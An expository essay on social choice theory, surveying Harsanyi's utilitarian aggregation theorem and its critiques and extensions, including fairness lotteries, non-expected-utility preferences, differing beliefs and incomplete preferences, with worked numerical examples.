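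With the square-root formula, the safe option scores 2, the shared gamble 1.99 and the solo gamble about 1.75. The observer therefore rejects a risk that person 1 wants to take and that doesn't affect person 2. The observer's decision can even depend on how well off unaffected people are. Fleurbaey points out that these people include the dead, so their past welfare could influence decisions about future risks.

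Fleurbaey proves that this problem has no solution within the approach. Requiring society to respect an equal risk taken by any part of the population while everyone else faces none, together with dominance, leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities. This is a stronger argument for the sum than Harsanyi's in one respect, because it does not assume expected utility for society and uses a much narrower Pareto condition.

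A partial compromise is to weight people's utilities by their final positions, for example by giving two thirds of the weight to whoever ends up worse off and one third to whoever ends up better off. The lottery on P and S then scores 1/2, and the one on Q and R scores 1/3. Fleurbaey shows that rules of this kind respect people's expected utilities whenever the risk cannot change who is worse off. The conflict remains in the solo gamble, because the risk there can change who is worse off.

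### Putting fairness into the outcomes

We may be able to keep all of Harsanyi's assumptions if we describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a coin toss is different from never having had a chance. Suppose that being denied a chance lowers person 2's utility by a further 0.2. Giving the good to person 1 outright then leads to (1, −0.2), with a sum of 0.8. The coin toss still leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with a sum of 1, so the toss is better. This is consistent with linearity because the toss scores no higher than its own outcomes, both of which now include fair treatment.

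John Broome has defended including fairness in utility in this way. Fleurbaey concludes that if fair chances matter in Diamond's example, the original utilities left out something relevant.

Saying exactly how to redescribe the outcomes is harder. *Fairness and risk attitudes* questions whether we can always do so without contradictions. One difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem applies to all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "person 1 wins after a fair toss" with certainty. That lottery is contradictory, because a toss that person 1 is certain to win is not fair.

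Redescription can also make the theorem less informative. An egalitarian could count being worse off than others as a further loss of utility, and then the sum would favour the lottery on P and S as well. Harsanyi's theorem would still require a sum but would no longer rule out a concern for equality. The dispute would then be about which harms should count and how much.

In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) examines when fairness requires a random choice and argues that a utilitarian account is inadequate. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) summarises Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When the good cannot be divided, a weighted lottery is used instead. If one of two people has a claim twice as strong as the other's, their chances should be two thirds and one third.

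This goes further than Diamond's objection, which concerns tied outcomes. Here the claims are unequal, and a planner who only added up the claims satisfied would give the good to the person with the stronger claim. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood have argued that weighted lotteries for indivisible goods are unacceptable.

### Keeping the sum and distrusting the intuition

Harsanyi denied that lotteries have any value for promoting fairness. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, similarly defends maximising a weighted sum of utilities. It concerns "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more. Such an AI would have to combine everyone's values, and according to the post, any rule other than maximising a weighted sum could lead it to a choice that is bad for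 everyone.

According to the post, equality is valuable only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already reflect. On this view, our intuitions about distributing goods may mislead us when we apply them to utility.

This argument works against a concern for equal results. Under Fleurbaey's square-root formula, a lottery with a 49 per cent chance of S and a 51 per cent chance of P scores 0.49, while the coin toss between Q and R scores 0.25. A planner using the formula would choose the lottery between S and P, although both people prefer the coin toss.

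The argument is much weaker against Diamond. Epstein and Segal's planner never opposes a unanimous preference, since their axioms include strong Pareto. The planner gives up only expected utility for society, and the post supports this assumption mainly by saying that people widely accept the expected utility axioms as necessary for rationality. One commenter replied that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises.

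Another commenter gave an example in which the planner seems to need a lottery. One agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of success. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would cannot choose paperclips or staples outright, since the loser's chance would fall to zero. A fair lottery gives each agent a 50 per cent chance. With equal weights, paperclips, staples and the lottery all have a sum of 1, so maximising the sum allows the lottery but does not require it.

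Another option raised in the discussion was to toss a coin first and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility function. This gives the agents fair chances, and the AI's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. But the agents' joint preference for tossing the coin still violates it, so the AI carries out their agreement without sharing that preference.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

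*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, by Federico Echenique and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, instead averages people's choices, so society may have to randomise.

Each person's expected-utility preferences vary at random, so they choose each option from a menu with some probability. A "person" can also stand for a group whose members have different preferences, in which case the probabilities are the shares of the group choosing each option. Ties have probability zero. Under the Pareto condition, if everyone's choice probabilities for a menu satisfy the same linear inequality, society's must satisfy it too. For instance, if everyone is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, society must be too.

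The main theorem is that society meets this condition on every menu exactly when there are fixed non-negative weights, adding up to 1, such that

society's probability of choosing x = α₁ × person 1's probability + … + αₙ × person n's probability.

For a single menu, this follows from a separating plane, much as the weights for an efficient choice do. Surprisingly, the same weights work for all menus. The proof shows that if no common weights existed, we could combine the evidence from different menus, at least approximately, into one large menu where the condition fails. The resulting rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one person with the given probabilities and lets that person choose. In Diamond's example with equal weights, each person gets the good with probability one half.

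Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey compare this rule with an ordinary sum when two equally large groups choose between a and b. Everyone's utility for b is 0:

| | Share with utility 1 for a | Share with utility −1 for a | Average utility of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 70% | −0.4 |

The averages add up to 0.4, so a planner who maximises the sum chooses a with probability 1. This violates the new Pareto condition, because neither group chooses a with probability above 0.9. A planner who follows the averaging rule chooses a with probability 0.6, halfway between the groups' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

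If group 2's preferences were three times as strong, its average would be −1.2, and maximising the sum would mean choosing b with certainty. Under the averaging rule, a would still be chosen with probability 0.6. Choice data cannot show which scale is right, and the averaging rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on how strong preferences are.

The approach can also be used when nobody draws lots. We can call society indifferent between two policies if it would choose each with probability one half. If everyone has equal weight, this means judging a price change by the median amount of money that people gain or lose, whereas economists usually use the mean. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey apply both measures to the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. Among consumers likely to buy a car, the mean loss was about $319, but the median loss was zero.

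But the new Pareto condition can conflict with the usual one. Suppose person 1 always chooses A from the running example's four outcomes, and person 2 always chooses B. Since neither ever chooses C, society cannot choose it under the new condition. With equal weights, society tosses a coin between A and B, as in random serial dictatorship, although both people would prefer getting C for certain to the coin toss.

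## When expected utility or shared probabilities are missing

Most results so far assume that people judge lotteries by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. Without these assumptions, a single efficient choice often still maximises a weighted sum of some kind, but finding one set of weights that works for all choices is much harder.

### Functions that are concave in the probabilities

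Suppose a function Vᵢ represents person i's preferences over lotteries, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher Vᵢ. Under expected utility, we can choose Vᵢ so that a mixture of two lotteries scores exactly the average of their scores. To find weights for an efficient lottery, we need only that a mixture scores at least the average:

Vᵢ(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λVᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)Vᵢ(q) for all lotteries p and q and every λ between 0 and 1.

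Functions with this property are concave in the probabilities. For example, someone who is unsure of their own tastes may score a lottery by the lowest of several expected utilities. This score is concave because each expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

The proof is nearly the same as before. The average of two attainable vectors may no longer be attainable, but mixing the two lotteries gives everyone at least the average. Adding every vector that lies below an attainable one therefore makes the set convex without changing its efficient points. A separating plane then gives non-negative weights, not all zero, for each efficient lottery.

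As in the quarter disc, some of these weights may have to be zero. Suppose there are two people and two outcomes, and a lottery picks person 1's favourite with probability t and person 2's favourite with probability 1 − t. If V₁ = t and V₂ = √(1 − t), then t = 1 is efficient, but it maximises a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂ only if person 2's weight is zero.

### The same preferences in different numbers

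Now let V₁ = t² and V₂ = (1 − t)². Person 1 still wants t as high as possible and person 2 wants it as low as possible, so every t is efficient. At t = ½, the weighted sum is (w₁ + w₂)/4. It is w₁ at t = 1 and w₂ at t = 0, and the larger of these is at least (w₁ + w₂)/2. So t = ½ does not maximise any weighted sum of these functions.

But t² ranks the lotteries as t does, and (1 − t)² ranks them as 1 − t does, so we can use t and 1 − t instead without changing anyone's preferences. With equal weights, every lottery then has a sum of 1, so every lottery is a maximiser, including t = ½. In the square-root example, the same change also preserves everyone's preferences, and it makes t = 1 a maximiser of a weighted sum with positive weights.

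If one set of functions fails, that therefore doesn't show that a choice has no utilitarian representation. We would have to show that every permitted set fails. This is impossible for a single choice if we permit all continuous functions, at least when people's preferences are continuous and there are finitely many outcomes.

To see why, let e be an efficient lottery, and shift each person's function so that e scores 0. Because e is efficient, no other lottery can raise anyone's score above 0 without lowering someone else's below 0. As the largest loss shrinks to zero, the largest possible gain does too. We can therefore stretch the negative part of everyone's scale until the largest loss always exceeds the sum of the gains. The stretched functions represent the same preferences, and no lottery has a higher sum than e.

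The claim that a single efficient choice maximises a sum of utilities is therefore informative only if we restrict the utility functions. Expected utility restricts them by requiring them to be linear in the probabilities. Alternatively, we can require the same functions to fit several choices. In the earlier example with three people and six outcomes, x, y and z are each efficient, but no functions that agree with the rankings give all three the highest total. That argument used only the rankings of sure outcomes, so it holds however people judge lotteries.

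### Comparing lotteries two at a time

Some preferences cannot be represented by any function that gives each lottery a score. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes a, b, c, d and prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome when we draw from both independently. Consider three lotteries:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
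| r | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

The person prefers p to q, because p gives the better outcome with probability 60 per cent. They prefer q to r, because q does better with probability 40 per cent and worse with probability 36 per cent. They also prefer r to p, again by 60 per cent to 40, so their preferences form a cycle. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites an experimental study by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence of such cycles.

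Skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982, allows for these cycles. A function φ(p, q) measures how strongly a person prefers p to q, and is negative if they prefer q. It has two properties:

- **Skew symmetry.** Swapping the lotteries reverses the sign, so φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q).
- **Bilinearity.** The value for two lotteries is the average of the values for their outcomes, so φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y), summed over all pairs of outcomes.

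Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = U(p) − U(q). In general, the preferences can violate both independence and transitivity.

Aziz and colleagues prove that a lottery p is efficient for such preferences exactly when there are positive weights for which

w₁φ₁(p, q) + w₂φ₂(p, q) + … + wₙφₙ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

With p held fixed, φᵢ(q, p) is linear in q, so it works like an expected utility function under which p scores 0. If p is efficient, no q scores at least 0 for everyone and above 0 for someone, so by the theorem for finitely many outcomes, p maximises a weighted sum of these functions with positive weights. The functions depend on p, so testing another lottery requires different ones. The sum therefore compares p with other lotteries rather than measuring total welfare.

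The same idea extends Carroll's theorem about sets of possible utility functions. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, an unpleasant task can go to Alice (a), to Bob (b) or to nobody (c). Alice prefers b to a and c to a with equal strength, say 1. She may prefer b to c or c to b, but with strength below 1. Expected utility would force her to be indifferent between b and c, but the more general model does not. Bob's preferences mirror hers. If φ(c, b) is the strength of Alice's preference for c over b, negative when she prefers b, then she prefers c to a coin toss between a and b with strength ½ + ½φ(c, b). This is positive because φ(c, b) is above −1. Bob also prefers c to the toss, so a planner can reject the toss without knowing more about their preferences.

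A planner who knows only rankings can no longer safely rely on stochastic dominance. Brandl (2013), in *Efficiency and Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, considers someone who ranks three outcomes x, y, z, with strength of preference 1 for x over y, 1 for x over z, and 4 for y over z. One lottery gives each outcome probability 1/3, and another gives x, y and z probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The first stochastically dominates the second, but the person prefers the second because φ, the expected strength of preference for the first over the second, is −1/18. Dominance becomes reliable again if we assume that a better outcome always has at least as strong an advantage over any third outcome. That assumption fails here because x is better than y but has a weaker advantage over z.

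Under expected utility, every inefficient lottery is dominated by an efficient one. Aziz and colleagues show that, because of cycles, this can fail when each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better outcome. Efficient lotteries still exist, but a group that starts from an inefficient one may not be able to reach them with everyone's consent.

### Adding up pairwise comparisons

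Harsanyi's theorem does not extend to skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Brandl and Brandt report that Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1987 that Pareto indifference does not imply a weighted sum in this setting, even in stronger forms. Brandl and Brandt recover the weighted sum by requiring a rule that assigns a social preference to every list of individual preferences to also satisfy Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

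One approach assumes that individual and social preferences are continuous, convex and satisfy a mild symmetry condition. Convexity implies that if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is any mixture of them. Continuity and convexity together guarantee a most preferred lottery in every closed convex set of lotteries, even when preferences have cycles.

Suppose there are at least five outcomes and people may rank them in any order. If the rule must also satisfy strong Pareto and treat everyone alike, only one rule remains, which Brandl and Brandt call pairwise utilitarianism. It requires everyone to prefer the lottery more likely to give the better outcome, and it adds up their φ functions with equal weights.

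They illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who rank four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so simple majority voting produces a cycle. Pairwise utilitarianism chooses a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. On average, this mixture ties with each of A, B and C and beats D by 65 votes. The delegates can use the mixture as a lottery, or they can divide the money in these proportions if their preferences over divisions follow the same pattern.

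The result still adds across individuals, but it does not weigh large gains against small ones. A delegate who barely prefers A to B has as much influence on the comparison between them as one who cares a great deal. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their rule is no more utilitarian than approval voting or Borda's rule, which also add up scores based only on rankings or approvals.

### Keeping independence and dropping the other axioms

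If we keep independence, much more of Harsanyi's theorem holds. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity and completeness and represent preferences by lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

Such lists can express preferences in which one consideration always comes first. In the quarter disc, an observer who maximises in rounds can choose (1, 0), but violates continuity. We can represent this observer by the list (u₁, u₁ + u₂), comparing first entries and using second entries only to break ties. This list is the sum of (u₁, u₁), which represents person 1's preferences, and (0, u₂), which represents person 2's. A sum of individual utilities still represents the observer's ranking if we allow utilities to be lists.

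Lists can also represent an inability to compare. Suppose someone cannot say whether a unit of fame is better than a unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. We can give a unit of fame the list (⅔, ⅓) and a unit of love (⅓, ⅔), and call one option at least as good as another exactly when both of its entries are at least as high. Then neither unit is at least as good as the other. Two units of fame have the list (4/3, ⅔), so they are better than one unit of love.

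In a finite population, Pareto indifference and strong Pareto are enough for a sum of this kind when individuals can compare everything, but generally not when individual preferences are incomplete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, therefore add another condition. If one person cannot compare x and y, and everyone else finds x at least as good, society must not rank x at least as high as y. Social preferences can then again be represented by a sum of individual utilities. But under this condition, one person's inability to compare x and y prevents society from ranking x at least as high as y, even when everyone else strongly prefers x.

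### A duel that both people want

So far, everyone has agreed on the probability of each outcome. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong when people disagree. Two gentlemen may fight a duel that one of them will not survive. Each has a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from no duel and −5 from losing. If each believes that he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, each has an expected utility of

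0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1.

Both therefore prefer the duel. But whoever wins, their utilities sum to 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if there is no duel.

We can add the utilities in two ways. If we calculate each man's expected utility from his own beliefs and then add the two, the duel scores 0.2 and is better than no duel. If we first add the men's utilities for each result, the duel scores −4 whatever the result. With shared probabilities the two methods always agree, because we can change the order of addition. Here they disagree because the men's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170 per cent.

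The first method still works for a single efficient choice if the group can randomise with a coin whose odds everyone accepts. Each person's expected utility is linear in the coin's probabilities, so the utility possibility set is convex and the efficient choice maximises a weighted sum of utilities. But that sum includes gains that cannot all happen, so it is a poor measure of what the group will get.

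### Why society may have to follow one person

Harsanyi's theorem also requires society to rank options by expected utility, using a single set of beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this is generally impossible if people have different beliefs and society must respect every unanimous preference. According to Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026), the result is a dictatorship, in which society follows one person's preferences.

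A simple bet shows why. Person 1 thinks that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and person 2 thinks it is 40 per cent. Suppose that society gives both people positive weight and puts the chance at 55 per cent. A bet changes only person 1's utility, adding 1 if it rains and subtracting 2 if it doesn't:

| Whose belief | Chance of rain | Expected change in person 1's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70% | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
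| Society | 55% | 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35 |

Person 1 wants the bet and person 2 is indifferent, but society rejects it, which violates the Pareto condition. We can adjust the stakes to construct a similar bet whenever society's beliefs differ from person 1's. Society must therefore share person 1's beliefs if it gives person 1 any weight. The same is true of person 2, so if the two disagree, one of them must have zero weight.

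The argument needs outcomes that affect only one person, which Independent Prospects guarantees. It also assumes that society has no reason to question person 1's estimate of the weather when only person 1 cares about the bet.

### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues argue that the duellists' agreement is spurious, because it arises only from opposite tastes combined with contradictory beliefs. They therefore weaken the Pareto condition by applying Pareto indifference only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every relevant event. The duellists disagree about these probabilities, so the condition no longer requires society to prefer the duel.

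Their theorem assumes that everyone, including society, maximises expected utility by their own beliefs, and that events can be divided as finely as we like. The restricted condition then holds exactly when

- society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions, up to a constant, and
- society's probability for every event is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

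The first part follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because options with agreed probabilities are ordinary lotteries. The second part is more surprising, since the condition does not mention society's beliefs. The proof starts with an event E that everyone thinks has a 50 per cent chance. Everyone is indifferent between getting x if E happens and y otherwise, and the same bet with x and y swapped, so society must be indifferent too. If society prefers one of x and y to the other, it must therefore also give E a 50 per cent chance. Because events can be divided finely, Gilboa and colleagues extend this agreement to show that society's probabilities depend linearly on the individuals'.

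The weights on beliefs are separate from the weights on utilities, so society could rely mostly on a meteorologist's view of the weather while giving everyone's interests equal weight. The theorem allows negative weights in both sums, and excluding them requires stronger conditions. In the duel, equal weights on utilities give a total of −4 whatever society believes about who will win. But Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that it should be prevented.

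Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction. Society should respect a unanimous preference only if there is some shared belief under which everyone would have that preference. In the duel, a man must have at least a 5/6 chance of winning to want to fight, and no shared belief gives both men such a chance. If losing lowered his utility by only 0.5, a one-third chance would be enough. A shared belief that each man had a 50 per cent chance would then justify fighting for both, even if each actually believed that his own chance was 85 per cent.

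Agreement on probabilities can be misleading too. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) object that a restricted Pareto condition can conflict with what people would want after sharing their private information. Suppose that two people start with a 50 per cent chance for some event, and each then gets separate, independent evidence that raises it to 80 per cent. A policy gives both a utility of 1 if the event happens and −6 otherwise:

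| Belief | Chance of the event | Expected utility for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | 80% | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 |
| With the evidence combined | 94% | 0.94 − 0.35 = 0.59 |

Both oppose the policy and agree on the probability, so the restricted condition requires society to oppose it too. Yet both would support it if they shared their information. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help, because both put the probability at 80 per cent and the average is therefore the same.

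Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto condition only to uncertainty about which people almost agree, whatever their other beliefs. For instance, people with very different weather forecasts may all think there is about a one-half chance that the digit in a distant decimal place of tomorrow's temperature will be even. The condition applies to sequences of options for which this agreement becomes closer and closer. It still implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but society can form its beliefs from all the evidence.

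### Caution about unknown probabilities

Shared beliefs do not guarantee a weighted sum if people are cautious about unknown probabilities. Suppose two people think the chance of rain is between 30 and 70 per cent, and judge each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Under the first option, person 1 gets a utility of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and person 2 gets the reverse. Under the second, both get 0.4 for certain.

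The lowest expected utility of the first option is 0.3 for each person, so both prefer the second. But if society adds the utilities and judges each option by its lowest expected total, the first option gives 1 whatever the weather, and the second gives 0.8. Society's preference is the opposite of both people's because their risks cancel out in the total.

*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007) proves that aggregation is possible only if society is neutral towards uncertainty, and that it fails for people who consider several probabilities, even if they all consider the same ones. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) proves a similar impossibility for a wide class of preferences. The exception is when everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

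These results concern one social preference over all options. A single efficient choice is easier to represent, because each person's cautious score, the lowest of several expected utilities, is concave under mixing. With an agreed randomising device, every efficient choice therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two people's cautious scores, with non-negative weights. In the example, equal weights give 0.6 to the first option and 0.8 to the second, which both people prefer.

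Weaker Pareto conditions can again help. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets society consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across them. Two restricted Pareto conditions then hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted average of individual utilities and each of its distributions is a weighted average of individual ones. Society's caution can therefore reflect only disagreement between people.

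### People who cannot compare some options

When a set of utility functions represents a person's incomplete preferences, one lottery is at least as good as another for that person only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Carroll's sets have a similar form but describe what a planner does not know about people's tastes, whereas here the people themselves are undecided.

Danan and colleagues show that Pareto indifference becomes much weaker in this setting, because an undecided person is rarely indifferent. In their example, person 2 has two utility functions, a and b, and all mixtures of them:

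| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2, a | Person 2, b | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people are indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical, so Pareto indifference places no restriction on society's preferences. Society's utility is person 1's utility plus 2a − b, where a and b are two of person 2's utility functions. It therefore gives person 2 a positive weight under a and a negative weight under b, and no single utility function for person 2 would produce the same result. Semistrong Pareto rules out the negative weight, subject to a technical condition on the sets of utility functions.

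Even then, society can be more decisive than any of its members. Suppose person 1's utility is 1 higher for policy A than for policy B. Person 2 is undecided, and their utility for A minus their utility for B could be anything from −3 to 3. Society may use only the utility function for which this difference is −3 and give both people equal weight. B then wins by 2, although neither person thinks B is at least as good as A.

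*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* rules this out with its Pareto\* principle, under which society must not find B at least as good as A if nobody does. As we saw, society must then use every combination of individual functions, including the one in which person 2's difference is 3 and A wins. If everyone has the same set of utility functions, Pareto\* and semistrong Pareto together require society to have that set too, up to the choice of scales. Without Pareto\*, society could ignore some doubts that everyone shares.

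### People who are unsure of the probabilities

Incomplete beliefs offer at most a limited way round Mongin's impossibility. Suppose each person considers a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and prefers one option to another only if every probability in the range supports it. *Robust social decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) studies this case. As Nakamura summarises the result, the Pareto condition again leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but society's range must lie within the range of every person who has positive weight.

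If person 1 puts the chance of rain between 40 and 60 per cent, and person 2 puts it between 50 and 70, society can use any range within 50 to 60 per cent and count both people. If their ranges do not overlap, society must ignore one of the two people.

Nakamura shows that even overlapping ranges may not be enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, each person has a function cᵢ(p) that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. Person i finds option f at least as good as g if, for every probability p,

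expected utility of f + cᵢ(p) ≥ expected utility of g.

A large cᵢ(p) makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so implausible probabilities matter less. If outcomes exist that affect each person alone, the Pareto condition implies that society's utility is a weighted sum and that its own function c₀ satisfies

c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p.

Suppose person 1 finds 50 per cent most plausible and person 2 finds 51 per cent most plausible, with every other probability less plausible to each. At every p, at least one of c₁(p) and c₂(p) is positive, so c₀(p) is also positive if both people have positive weight. But c₀ must be zero at whichever probability society finds most plausible. Society must therefore give one person zero weight, even though the two people's beliefs are almost identical.

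This is a strong reason to limit the Pareto condition instead of looking for more flexible beliefs. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues restrict it to choices where everyone has the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Society's utility is still a weighted sum, and each probability society considers must be an average of individual ones. If person 1's range for rain is 20 to 40 per cent and person 2's is 60 to 80, society can consider any probabilities from 20 to 80 per cent. It could also settle on exactly 30 per cent, which ignores person 2's beliefs.

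*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a version of Pareto\* for choices with common tastes. Under this condition, whichever probability is taken from each person's range, society must consider some average of them. In the example, taking 40 and 60 per cent means that society must consider at least one probability between them, so it can settle on 50 per cent but not on 30. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable restriction can also rescue the model in which people find some probabilities more plausible than others.
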